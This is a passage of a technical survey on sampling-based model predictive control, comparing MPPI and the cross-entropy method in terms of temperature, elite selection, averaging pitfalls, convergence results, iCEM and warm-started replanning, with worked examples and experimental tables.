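| λ | Weights for costs 0, 1 and 2 | Effective sample size | KL from equal weights (nats) | Weighted average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
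| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 2.98 | 0.003 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.96 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | 1.0001 | 1.098 | 0.00005 |

At λ = 10, the planner weights the candidates almost equally. At λ = 1, each additional unit of cost divides the weight by *e*, about 2.7. At λ = 0.1, the planner gives almost all the weight to the best candidate. Lowering λ further would change almost nothing, since the KL divergence has nearly reached its maximum of ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

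### When the temperature is too low for the batch

The same limit applies to any batch. The divergence of *N* weights from equal weights is ln *N* minus their entropy. Entropy is never negative, so this divergence can't exceed ln *N* nats, which is 5.7 nats for 300 candidates. The target distribution's divergence from the proposal has no such limit. With linear costs, it is 2 nats at λ = σ/2 and 50 nats at λ = σ/10. A batch of 300 can't represent a target 50 nats away, so MPPI returns approximately the best candidate. Selecting the best of 300 gives a divergence of only 4.7 nats from the proposal.

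The effective sample size shows how quickly this happens. If the costs are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the share of a very large batch that effectively contributes to the average is e^(−σ²/λ²). This is 37% at λ = σ and 1.8% at λ = σ/2. At λ = σ/3, one effective sample requires about 8,000 candidates. The average then no longer smooths out the randomness of the search, and the plan can change a lot from one step to the next. Williams and colleagues observed that when most weights round to zero, the controller "oscillates between solutions instead of converging".

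Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*, divide MPPI's error into two parts. Let *U*\* be the truly optimal plan in the model, *U*∞ the plan that MPPI would return with infinitely many samples, and *U* the plan that it actually returns. Then

$$\|U-U^*\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|U-U_\infty\|}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\|U_\infty-U^*\|}_{\text{temperature bias}}.$$

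The bias exists because the mean of the tilted distribution is usually not the optimal plan. Under certain smoothness conditions, the bias shrinks in proportion to the temperature λ if the noise shrinks along with λ. Lowering the temperature also increases the sampling error, because it leaves fewer effective samples.

Lei and colleagues bound both parts without assuming smooth or convex costs. If no plan costs more than *C*, their bound on the sampling error is proportional to exp(*C*²/2λ²)/√*N*. Lowering λ from *C* to *C*/2 requires 20 times as many samples for the same guarantee, and lowering it again to *C*/4 multiplies that number by another 160,000. These are worst-case figures, but the Gaussian example has the same exponential dependence on 1/λ². Their bound on the bias falls as λ does and is larger when the proposal rarely produces plans near the optimum.

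Narrowing the noise without lowering the temperature does not generally remove the bias. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points out that all the candidates then converge to the current plan, so MPPI returns that plan whether it is good or bad.

One compromise is to start with a high λ and lower it over several rounds of sampling. Earlier methods multiplied λ by a fixed factor each round. Wang and colleagues choose the factor from the entropy of the weights, divided by its maximum, ln *N*. When this ratio is near 1, the weights are almost equal and λ can safely fall a long way, but when a few candidates dominate and the ratio is near 0, λ falls more slowly. The logarithm of the effective sample size is never more than the entropy, so low entropy guarantees that the effective sample size is small. They also calculate an entropy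 threshold below which their error guarantee no longer holds, and lower λ more cautiously below that threshold. For 300 samples, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 10% risk of exceeding it, the threshold is 4.57 nats, equivalent to 97 equally weighted candidates.

The new method was compared with fixed cooling on planning tasks for a point moving in a plane, with 100 runs per task. With three obstacles, the median number of iterations fell from 48 under fixed cooling to 13 under the new method (73% fewer). With one obstacle, it fell from 50 to 38 (24% fewer). Both methods solved these two tasks in every run. On the third task, which led through a narrow corridor, the new method succeeded in only 22% of runs, compared with 16% for fixed cooling.

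The three-obstacle task suggests that a planner can succeed with a small effective sample size. Within four iterations, the new method's effective sample size dropped from 91% of the batch to below 0.1%, or fewer than three of 3,000 candidates, yet every run succeeded. A version without the protective threshold was slightly faster, with a median of 12 iterations. The guarantee does not hold at low entropy, but a planner that has already found the right region may lose nothing by following one or two good candidates.

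### The controller executes an average

The tilted distribution *q*\* covers many plans, but the controller can execute only one. To choose one, Williams and colleagues assume that the machine carries out commands imprecisely, so that commanding a plan means choosing the centre of a Gaussian. They then look for the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from *q*\* to it. If the covariance is fixed, that Gaussian is centred on the mean of *q*\*.

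This step can discard much of the selection. Let *m* be the distance from the current plan to the mean of *q*\*. A short calculation splits the target's divergence exactly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\,m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^*\,\|\,\text{Gaussian centred on the mean}\big).$$

The first term moves the executed plan, while the second changes only the shape of the distribution, which averaging discards. For a linear cost, the second term is zero, so averaging discards nothing.

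The other extreme is an obstacle that the robot can pass equally well on either side. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pillar and chooses only its steering. The proposal is a Gaussian with mean 0 (straight ahead) and standard deviation 1. Steering between −1 and 1 hits the pillar and has a prohibitive cost, while any other value has zero cost. The target is then the Gaussian with its middle cut out. Only 32% of the proposal's probability remains, so the target's divergence from the proposal is ln(1/0.32), or 1.15 nats. But the two remaining halves are mirror images, so their mean is still 0, and the controller steers straight at the pillar despite the divergence.

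More samples do not help. In a batch of 300, about 95 candidates miss the pillar, and their average typically lies within 0.16 of zero, far inside the range that causes a collision. Lowering the temperature doesn't help in this example either, because all the candidates that miss the pillar have the same cost. If their costs differed, a low enough temperature would make the planner pick one candidate and therefore one side, though it might pick the other side at the next step.

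Averaging is safe if the cost is convex, meaning that a plan halfway between two others never costs more than the average of their costs. The cart's cost in the first example is convex, and the weighted average of its candidate plans cost 3.7, slightly less than the weighted average of their costs, 3.8. Obstacles can make the cost non-convex. *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (Patrick and Bakolas, 2024) gives several examples where the weighted average of good paths is not a safe path. In *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026), a simulated car using ordinary MPPI tended to keep heading for the obstacle, and many of its new candidates were useless because they were spread around a plan that collided with it.

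Defenders of MPPI reply that it shouldn't be judged by the whole plan, since the controller executes only the first action. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) notes that the theory behind MPPI treats the robot's own movements as noisy, which makes it optimal to drive straight at the obstacle for a while. Noise will soon push the robot to one side, so steering early could be wasted effort. Honda calls this delayed decision-making and adds that with moving obstacles or little time, the decision may come too late. The defence also depends on frequent replanning, because a controller that executes a long stretch of the average plan before searching again cannot correct it along the way.

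Most remedies keep plans from the two sides separate. Patrick and Bakolas group the rollouts into clusters, which makes the average less likely to cross an unsafe region. Honda describes a similar method that averages within each cluster and executes the lowest-cost result. The expectation–maximization version of MPPI replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of two, one for each side. Another option is to reverse the KL divergence when fitting the Gaussian. The usual direction penalizes the Gaussian for missing part of the target, which places it between the two sides, while the reverse direction penalizes it for covering bad plans, which places it on one side. But the reverse problem has no closed-form solution and needs an iterative search, whereas ordinary MPPI computes one weighted average.

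Averaging also makes optimization pressure harder to measure. With very many samples, MPPI returns nearly the same plan every time it searches from the same state. Even at an infinite temperature, where costs have no effect, the executed plan stays very close to the current one, so its distribution is far narrower than the proposal. The KL divergence between these two distributions would be large even though no selection had occurred. A better measure is the divergence of the target distribution from the proposal, or the part of that divergence due to the shift in the mean.

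### MPPI as gradient descent

MPPI never computes a gradient of the cost, but Fazlyab and colleagues show that its update is a step of gradient descent on another function. For a plan μ at the centre of the proposal, that function is −λ*F*, the left side of the earlier bound. It is a smoothed version of the cost, which combines the costs of all the plans around μ and gives most influence to the cheap ones. It has a gradient even if the cost has jumps, because shifting a Gaussian slightly changes every average only slightly. The gradient is

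$$-\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[v]-\mu\big),$$

where *v* now stands for a whole plan. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from μ. If that multiple is the matrix Σ/λ (a *preconditioner*), everything cancels except the mean of *q*\*, which is MPPI's new plan.

They prove that for suitable step sizes, repeated updates never increase the smoothed cost and its gradient approaches zero. The proof assumes exact averages, which would take infinitely many samples, and a bounded set of permitted plans. It covers MPPI's own step size if the noise variance in every direction is at least a twelfth of the squared diameter of the permitted set. If the cart's pushes must lie between −1 and 1, this requires a standard deviation of about 0.6 for a single push and 1.8 for each push in a plan of ten, which is larger than the largest permitted push. The condition is sufficient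 but not necessary, so practical planners with narrower noise may still converge.

The gradient can vanish even when the plan is bad. It vanishes when the robot steers straight at the pillar, because the mean of *q*\* equals the current plan. This point is unstable, however. The next update multiplies any small deviation from such a point by the ratio of the target's variance to the proposal's, which is 2.5 for the pillar. If chance moves the first plan to 0.16 and the robot's situation hardly changes, the next three searches produce steering of about 0.40, 0.92 and 1.59. The robot then misses the pillar, as the defenders of MPPI would expect, provided it has time for all four searches.

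Making more updates per control step can improve the plan, but it takes longer. With a simulated car among obstacles and 1,024 samples per update, Fazlyab and colleagues reduced the average cost from 26.1 to 23.9 by making ten updates instead of one. The running time rose from 16.8 to 47.8 seconds.

### Reaching the global optimum

*Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Fiedler and Borghi, 2026) proves a stronger result under different assumptions. The cost may have kinks, jumps and several local optima, but it must have a single global optimum, and plans at any given distance from that optimum must be worse by at least some fixed amount. With infinitely many samples and a low enough temperature, MPPI then comes as close to the optimum as desired from any starting point within a chosen distance. The convergence is *semi-global*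 because a larger starting distance may require a lower temperature, so no single temperature works for every start.

One example has a global optimum at 0 and a worse local optimum at 3. With noise of standard deviation 0.35, MPPI started at 4 and got stuck near 3 at all three temperatures tested. With standard deviation 1, it escaped the local optimum. At λ = 1/3 it ended about 0.004 from the global optimum, and at λ = 1 it was still about 0.2 away after twelve updates. The infinite-sample theorem holds for any noise width, but narrow noise can require a much lower temperature.

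Under the same assumptions about the cost, MPPI with finitely many samples also comes close to the optimum with high probability, if the batch is large enough. To calculate how large, they add the assumption that the cost is bowl-shaped close to the optimum. If the plan contains *d* numbers, the guaranteed error is ε, and the noise is the same in every direction, with standard deviation *s*, the required number of samples grows like

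$$e^{r^2/2s^2}\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{d},$$

where *r* is the largest allowed distance between the first plan and the optimum. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples for a plan of ten numbers, and 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many for a plan of 56. Starting five standard deviations away multiplies the number by another 270,000. No real controller can draw that many samples. Fiedler and Borghi do not claim that the constants in their theorems are easy to find, and they present the result as a contribution to understanding MPPI. It shows that suitable temperatures and sample counts exist, but it is of little use for setting them.

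This proof and the one by Lei and colleagues both assume a unique optimum, so neither covers the pillar. Fiedler and Borghi say they assumed this because averaging is known to cause trouble when there are several optima. The gradient-descent result covers the pillar, but it guarantees only a lower smoothed cost.

A lower smoothed cost does not always mean better performance. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares MPPI with more elaborate planners on a simulated point mass among fourteen obstacles, using the same budget of 131,072 rollouts. At a temperature of 3,000, MPPI reached the goal in all 100 trials with an average smoothed cost of 13,708. One rival planner lowered the smoothed cost to 7,580 but succeeded in only 90 trials, and another lowered it to 8,121 but succeeded in only 40. Both also had a higher cost in execution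 than MPPI.

A likely reason is that the smoothed cost describes a cloud of noisy plans, while the controller executes the plan at its centre. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that the smoothed cost always lies between the cost of the best plan and the average cost of plans drawn from the proposal. At very high temperatures it approaches that average, so a planner can lower it by keeping a wide margin from obstacles. The margin protects against noise in the sampled plans, but the executed plan has no such noise. The two rival planners did keep further from the obstacles. At a temperature of 15, MPPI and the better rival both succeeded in every trial, with nearly the same execution cost.

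## Repeated elite selection in the cross-entropy method

MPPI moves only the centre of its proposal distribution, while the cross-entropy method refits both the centre and the width several times per search. Each round after the first therefore draws from a distribution that earlier rounds have shaped, which makes the total amount of selection harder to calculate than for best-of-*n*.

### From rare events to good plans

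Reuven Rubinstein introduced CEM in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events. In 2005, de Boer, Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein published a tutorial that planning papers still cite. One example of a rare event is a standard Gaussian variable exceeding 5. Its probability is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a plain simulation needs millions of draws to produce it even once. Importance sampling, the technique behind MPPI's weights, avoids this by drawing from a distribution in which the event is common. The ideal distribution is the original one restricted to the event, but its formula contains the probability being estimated.

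Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, derive CEM as a way around this obstacle. The method starts with an easier event, such as landing in the best tenth of the samples, and restricts the sampling distribution to that event. It then chooses a new Gaussian to minimize the KL divergence from the restricted distribution to the Gaussian. Only one part of that divergence, the cross-entropy, depends on the new Gaussian, which explains the method's name. The solution is the Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the samples that passed the threshold. Sampling from it makes a harder threshold reachable, and the process repeats.

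For a planner, the rare event is a very low cost. One search goes like this:

1. Draw *N* plans from a Gaussian.
2. Run them through the model and add up their costs.
3. Keep the best fraction ρ, the *elites*.
4. Set the mean and the standard deviation of the Gaussian to those of the elites.
5. Go back to 1, for a fixed number of rounds.

Some versions then execute the mean of the last Gaussian, while others execute the best plan found. If the planner stopped after step 3 of the first round and executed a random elite, it would be a quantilizer. From the second round on, the elites come from the latest Gaussian instead of the original one, and the method does not penalize distance from where the search began.

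Most planners calculate a separate standard deviation for each number in the plan and ignore correlations, because they have too little data to estimate them. In one robot-arm task in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026), a plan consists of 125 numbers. A full covariance matrix would have 7,875 distinct entries, which the planner would have to estimate from 32 elites.

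The number of evaluations is the number of candidates times the number of rounds. With 300 candidates and 30 rounds, Maes and colleagues evaluated 9,000 plans per search in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They used ten rounds, or 3,000 evaluations, in their other tasks. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* reports 4,500 evaluations for its robot-arm task, with a stricter elite fraction of 10 in 300. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a planner that searches for a plan and a fallback together. This planner also evaluates 4,500 candidates, but it simulates eight possible futures for each, or 36,000 per search.

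### Does selection compound?

Keeping the best tenth of a batch applies log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of selection. These bits don't simply add up over rounds in CEM, because each round draws from a Gaussian fitted to the previous elites, which changes the total substantially. If each round drew from the elites' exact distribution, the best tenth of the best tenth would be the best hundredth. Each round would then add log₂(1/ρ) bits, where ρ is the fraction kept, and 30 rounds would apply 100 bits.

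The simplest test is a plan with a single number, a cost that falls steadily as the number rises, and unlimited samples. The first proposal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With ρ = 0.1, the elites are the values above *z* = 1.28. If φ is the Gaussian density, their mean and variance are

$$m=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\rho}=1.755,\qquad s^2=1+zm-m^2=0.169.$$

So the first round moves the mean by 1.755 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to *s* = 0.41 of its value. The second round does exactly the same on the smaller scale, moving the mean by another 1.755 × 0.41. The steps form a geometric series, and the mean can never get further than

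$$1.755\,(1+0.41+0.41^2+\dots)=\frac{1.755}{1-0.411}\approx 2.98.$$

| Rounds | Mean | Standard deviation | Bits if selection compounded | Tail measure of the mean (bits) | KL divergence from first proposal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 0.01 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.0001 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 18.5 |
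| 30 | 2.98 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 99.7 | 9.4 | 44.1 |

The compounding rule is roughly right for two or three rounds and then fails. The search stalls at a point that about one in 700 plans from the first proposal would beat, a tail of 9.4 bits, and the last 25 of the 30 rounds move the mean by less than 0.04. The cost still falls as steeply there as it did at the start, so the stall is purely *premature convergence*, meaning that the proposal becomes too narrow before the search reaches an optimum. Blind search would do better here, since the best of 9,000 random plans lies 3.8 standard deviations out on average.

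Keeping a smaller fraction of plans as elites narrows the proposal faster, but it also makes each step of the mean larger, enough that the mean can move farther overall. It can move 3.44 standard deviations when 10 of 300 plans are kept, but only 2.50 when a quarter are kept.

Longer plans behave differently. In the earlier example where the score was the cart's velocity after ten pushes, all the pushes matter equally. The elites have similar velocities but reach them through many different combinations of pushes, so each push still varies almost as much as before. If the planner refits each push separately, the standard deviation of each push falls by only 4% per round. With unlimited samples, 30 rounds raise the average velocity by 30 of its original standard deviations, and further rounds can bring the total increase to at most 41. A result 30 standard deviations out has a tail of about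 660 bits, more than six times what the compounding rule predicts. Real limits on the size of a push would stop the search sooner, but those limits don't depend on the elite fraction.

Experiments also suggest that later rounds are more useful for large plans. *CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) compared 5 and 50 rounds of 100 candidates each, using learned models and 45-step plans. The extra rounds clearly improved performance for a running robot with 6 action dimensions and a humanoid with 17, but made little difference for a pole on a cart, which has one.

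The compounding rule can overestimate or underestimate because the KL divergences between successive rounds do not sum to the total divergence from the start. Shifting a Gaussian by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of half a nat. A second shift of the same size gives another half nat relative to the new position, but the total divergence from the start is 2 nats, because it grows with the square of the distance. Narrowing the Gaussian has the opposite effect, since each later step covers less distance.

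In the one-number example, the tail measure of selection stops at 9.4 bits when the cost stops improving, but the KL divergence keeps growing by 1.28 bits per round, without limit, because the planner specifies the same plan ever more precisely. The tail measure is therefore more informative about the quality of the plan found.

The unlimited KL divergence matters for safety. Best-of-*n* can make a plan at most *n* times as likely as before, even if the plan exploits a flaw in the model. CEM has no such limit, because its later rounds can concentrate on plans that were extremely rare in the first. This is one way additional rounds can make the executed plan worse.

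### What the early rounds decide

Premature convergence can also leave the search in the wrong region. Maes and colleagues note that CEM is not guaranteed to find the global optimum when the cost is not convex. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point that has to get past a round barrier, where the route below is slightly shorter than the route above. Their planner picks its starting plan by sampling and improves it with gradients, so it stays on whichever side the first samples favoured. It found the shorter route more often when the first search used more samples.

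In the pillar example, where both sides are equally good, the elites are a random selection from both. The new Gaussian is still centred on the pillar but is 1.6 times as wide as before. The search does not converge too early. However, executing the mean is as bad as in MPPI, even though any of the elites would miss the pillar.

Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, point out that CEM uses the model's ranking both to choose the final plan and to decide where to sample next. If the model underestimates the cost of some plans in the first round, the proposal moves towards them, and the planner may never sample plans that the model would have scored correctly.

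The experiment used two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". The planner ran four rounds of 256 candidates and kept 32 elites per round. One version of each search replaced the first set of elites with the 32 plans that had the lowest true cost, found by executing every candidate in the simulator. The other three rounds and the final choice still used the imperfect model. This change lowered the average true cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of robot and training run. As a share of the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of true cost in the first batch, the improvement was 33% for the walker and 77% for the cheetah.

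No real planner can make this correction, because it would have to execute every plan first. A planner can, however, reduce *search error*, which occurs when the search misses a plan with a lower predicted cost than the one it returns. Cai and colleagues tried to reduce it by using the model's gradient to improve a few of the best candidates in each round. They compared this with drawing more candidates on 52 trained models, counting one gradient as three simulated plans. The average return rose by 68 points for the ten models on which gradients had greatly lowered the predicted cost in an earlier test, but by only 0.2 for the other 42. The largest gains were on a humanoid and a dog, whose plans contain 63 and 114 numbers. On the remaining models, ordinary CEM seems to have searched well enough, so any shortfall in control must have had other causes.

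### Keeping the search wide

The most direct remedy for premature convergence is to set a minimum standard deviation. Cai and colleagues start at 0.35 and never go below 0.05. In the one-number example, a minimum of a twentieth of the initial value keeps the mean moving by 0.09 per round indefinitely, so the mean reaches 5.2 after 30 rounds instead of 2.98. But the minimum also prevents the candidates from settling closely around an optimum, which limits the precision of the final plan.

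Another common remedy is smoothing, which mixes the old mean and variance with those of the elites. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\mu_{\text{elite}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{elite}}.$$

The search is sensitive to chance because a small set of elites determines many parameters. Smoothing reduces this sensitivity but does less to prevent stalling. With α = 0.5, the mean in the one-number example stops at 3.7 instead of 2.98, and even with an extremely small α it would get no further than 4.2. If the planner smooths the standard deviation instead of the variance, the mean still stops at 2.98 but takes longer to get there.

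Receding-horizon planners usually also reset the standard deviation at every control step, so a very narrow proposal at the end of one search does not restrict the next search, which may need to account for a new obstacle.

### iCEM

*Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) combines several changes to CEM into a version called iCEM, designed to work with few enough candidates to control a robot in real time.

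The most important change in iCEM is its use of *coloured noise*, in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. Standard CEM draws the actions at different time steps independently, so they largely cancel out. The sum of thirty independent pushes has a standard deviation only 5.5 times that of one push, compared with 30 times if all the pushes were equal. Most random plans therefore make the robot tremble without moving it far. The power of coloured noise at frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*^β, so β = 0 gives ordinary independent noise and a larger β makes the actions change more slowly. To generate coloured noise, the planner splits independent noise into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, divides each amplitude by *f*^(β/2), and transforms the result back.

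The right β depends on the task. Pinneri and colleagues used 0.25 for a running robot, which needs rapid leg movements, 2 for a humanoid getting up from the floor, and 3.5 for a robot hand carrying a ball. For the humanoid, the successful plans had a spectrum close to β = 1.5 whether the planner sampled with β = 2 or β = 4. When β suits the task, the search needs less selection to find a good plan, as with the correlated noise of Pan and colleagues.

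iCEM also has a memory. Standard CEM discards all its candidates after each round, but iCEM adds 30% of the elites to the next round's candidates. It carries the same share over to the next control step, shifted forward in time. Reusing all of them would be counterproductive. Old elites would probably outscore most of the new candidates, and since they lie close together, the standard deviation would collapse in the first round.

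iCEM also reduces the number of new candidates by a factor of 1.25 each round, because a narrower search needs fewer, but never goes below twice the number of elites. It moves actions outside the permitted range to the edge of that range, which makes full-strength actions more common. It then executes the first action of the best plan it has found, whereas standard CEM executes the first action of the mean plan, which it has never tried in the model. iCEM adds the mean to the candidates in the last round, so it can still choose the mean if that plan scores best.

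Pinneri and colleagues gave every planner an exact simulator as its model. They then measured how many candidates per control step each planner needed to reach 90% of the performance that the best older version of CEM achieved with 4,000.

| Task | iCEM | Best older version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 312 | 840 | 2.7 times |
| Humanoid standing up | 121 | 372 | 3.1 times |
| Arm moving a box | 185 | 1,330 | 7.2 times |
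| Hand opening a door (reward only once it opens) | 45 | 985 | 21.9 times |
| Hand carrying a ball | 95 | 1,300 | 13.7 times |

iCEM saves the most samples on tasks where jittery random actions make no progress. With 100 candidates per control step, it carried the ball to its target in 90% of trials, while CEM with smoothing and a warm start never did. When the researchers added or removed iCEM's changes one at a time, coloured noise consistently had a very large effect. The next largest effects came from the memory and from executing the best plan. These differences mattered less with large sampling budgets.

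Because the simulators were exact, these figures measure only the efficiency of the search. Pinneri and colleagues also tried iCEM with models learned from images, with three training runs per task. On a running task, iCEM scored 532 with 366 candidates, while CEM scored 448 with the same number and 680 with 10,000. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, iCEM scored 539 and CEM with 10,000 candidates scored only 361, though those CEM scores varied widely between runs.

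Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck replaced the random draws with points calculated in advance to cover the Gaussian evenly. On two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart, their method achieved lower costs and smoother control than iCEM, especially with few samples.

### MPPI against elite averaging on a race track

In the best-known comparison of MPPI with CEM on a real machine, Williams and colleagues used both to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a roughly elliptical track 30 metres across. The car weighed 22 kg and carried all its computing hardware on board. They tested each controller at target speeds of 6, 8.5 and 11 metres per second, in both directions, and with two models learned from the same 30 minutes of human driving. One model was a small neural network, and the other combined 25 functions, most of them taken from vehicle physics.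 This made 24 settings, with 100 laps planned for each. They completed 17 settings, covering more than 1,700 laps and 100 kilometres. In the other seven, the car drove too recklessly or unstably to continue.

The CEM controller in this experiment differed from the standard algorithm. It drew one batch per control step and moved the plan to the unweighted average of the best 20% of samples, but it never refitted the standard deviation. Williams and colleagues left out the refitting because the spread "rapidly shrinks" once the search has found a good path, and on a race track a good path can become catastrophic within a few time steps. They tried several ways of letting the spread grow again, but none worked well in general. The two controllers had the same cost function and noise and differed only in their weights, so the experiment compares two weighting rules and does not test repeated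 elite selection.

With the neural network as the model, the results were as follows:

| Target speed and direction | MPPI: successful laps | MPPI: lap time (s) | CEM: successful laps | CEM: lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 16.98 | 100% | 12.61 |
| 6 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 16.03 | 100% | 12.58 |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 11.78 | 91% | 10.74 |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 12.16 | 85% | 10.83 |
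| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 9.27 | 66% | 8.42 |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | 10.09 | under 50% | not reported |

CEM was faster than MPPI at every target speed with lap times, but it crashed more often. Comparing the controllers at the same target speed makes CEM look better than it was, because the operator can change the target. CEM's fastest laps at a setting without failures took 12.58 seconds, while MPPI lapped in 9.27 seconds without a failure.

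Williams and colleagues attribute CEM's failures to its equal weights. The cost function adds a very large penalty for leaving the track, which shrinks for time steps further in the future, so MPPI gives practically no weight to a plan that is about to leave the track. CEM averages the best 20% of the candidates equally, so when fewer than 20% stay on the track, the average includes some plans that leave it. MPPI failed with the neural network only when driving clockwise at the highest speed, because the model predicted that the car would turn too sharply in corners when it actually turned too little.

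The physics-based model was less accurate, and both controllers did worse with it. At 6 m/s, MPPI still completed every lap, while CEM completed 83% of laps in one direction and 97% in the other. At 8.5 m/s, MPPI completed 89% in both directions, while CEM completed fewer than half, mostly because it hit the barriers. At 11 m/s, MPPI also completed fewer than half.

The experiment tested only one elite fraction and one temperature. A smaller elite fraction would have included fewer off-track plans, so the results do not show that equal weights are always worse.

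### When both planners search repeatedly

Fu and Ning provide a comparison in which CEM does refit its standard deviation. Both planners used the same learned world models and 30 rounds of 128 candidates. CEM kept the best quarter, and MPPI used fixed noise, with a temperature chosen separately for each task. With the standard world model, the success rates over 150 trials per task were:

| Task | CEM | MPPI |
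|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 89% | 64% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 63% | 59% |
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | 83% | 65% |
| Getting to another room through a door | 77% | 92% |

CEM was clearly better at pushing the block and reaching the target, probably because both tasks require a precise final position, which is easier to find with a narrowing search. MPPI was better at the two-room task, where a wall blocks the direct route to the goal. Increasing the number of candidates per round from 32 to 256 raised MPPI's success rate on this task from 82% to 95%, while CEM's went from 79% to 78%. This is what one would expect if CEM's proposal often became too narrow before the planner found the door.

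The cost function contributed to the problem, though. When Fu and Ning trained the world model to represent movements as straighter paths, which also changes the distances that the planner minimizes, CEM with the same settings succeeded in 97% of two-room trials, the same as MPPI.

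## Starting each search from the previous plan

A planner that executes one action and then searches again still has the rest of its last plan, which most planners use as a *warm start* for the next search. In plan shifting, the standard method, the controller drops the executed action, moves the rest forward one slot, fills the last slot with a default value and draws the next candidates around the result. Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control*, explain that this works because consecutive planning problems share all their actions except the first and the last. A planner that executes its whole plan before searching again has no actions left to shift. A starting plan can also come from a demonstration or a trained policy.

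Plan shifting turns short searches into one long local search on a problem that changes slightly at each step. In the race-track experiments of Williams and colleagues, the plan covered two seconds at 40 control steps a second, or 80 actions. Each action started at the end of the plan as zero steering and zero throttle, and 80 searches revised it before the car executed it. Meanwhile, the car moved and new track came within the horizon. Williams and colleagues call this reuse of the previous plan key to the controller's performance.

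### Whether selection adds up

Whether 80 weak searches have the same effect as one strong search depends on the base distribution *p*, from which MPPI's weights measure divergence. With the earlier linear cost *c*ᵀ*v* and noise covariance Σ, one search moves the plan to an offset of −Σ*c*/λ from the centre of *p*.

If *p* is always centred on doing nothing, every search has the same target, so repeating the search changes nothing. The warm start then only puts the candidates closer to the target, which makes the estimate more accurate. If *p* is centred on the previous plan, every search adds another −Σ*c*/λ. After *k* searches the plan has moved *k* times as far, and its KL divergence from the start has grown with the square of *k*:

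$$D_k=k^2\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma c}{2\lambda^2}.$$

The compromise by Williams and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is to centre *p* on α times the current plan *U*, with α between 0 and 1. Each search then gives

$$U_{\text{new}}=\alpha U-\frac{\Sigma c}{\lambda},\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad U=-\frac{\Sigma c}{\lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

The cart shows what this does to a single action. In the earlier example with weights 6, 3 and 1, one search at λ = 10 shifted the three pushes by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With plan shifting, a push starts in the third slot at zero and moves up one slot per search:

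| Search | Slot | Push with α = 0 | Push with α = 0.5 | Push with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | second | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | first, then executed | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.0 |

The executed push is the same as without a warm start when α = 0, and it is the sum of all three shifts when α = 1.

For a linear cost, *k* searches with α = 1 reach the same plan as a single search at temperature λ/*k*, but take far fewer samples. If each search has a divergence of 0.1 nats, the effective sample size is 82% of a large batch. Ten such searches move the plan 10 nats from its starting distribution. A single search with a divergence of 10 nats would have an effective share of e⁻²⁰, or about one candidate in 500 million, so no practical batch could make the same move in one search.

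On the race car, λ was 12.5 and λ(1−α) was 0.1, which makes α 0.992. If the same change to an action kept lowering the cost, the action would eventually settle 125 times as far from zero as one search moves it, as if the planner had searched once at a temperature of 0.1. But the car executes each action after 80 searches, by which point the action would have moved 59 times as far as in one search, and its divergence from the original distribution would be about 3,500 times as large. With α = 1, only the length of the horizon would limit the accumulation, and the factors would be 80 and 6,400.

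### The previous plan as memory

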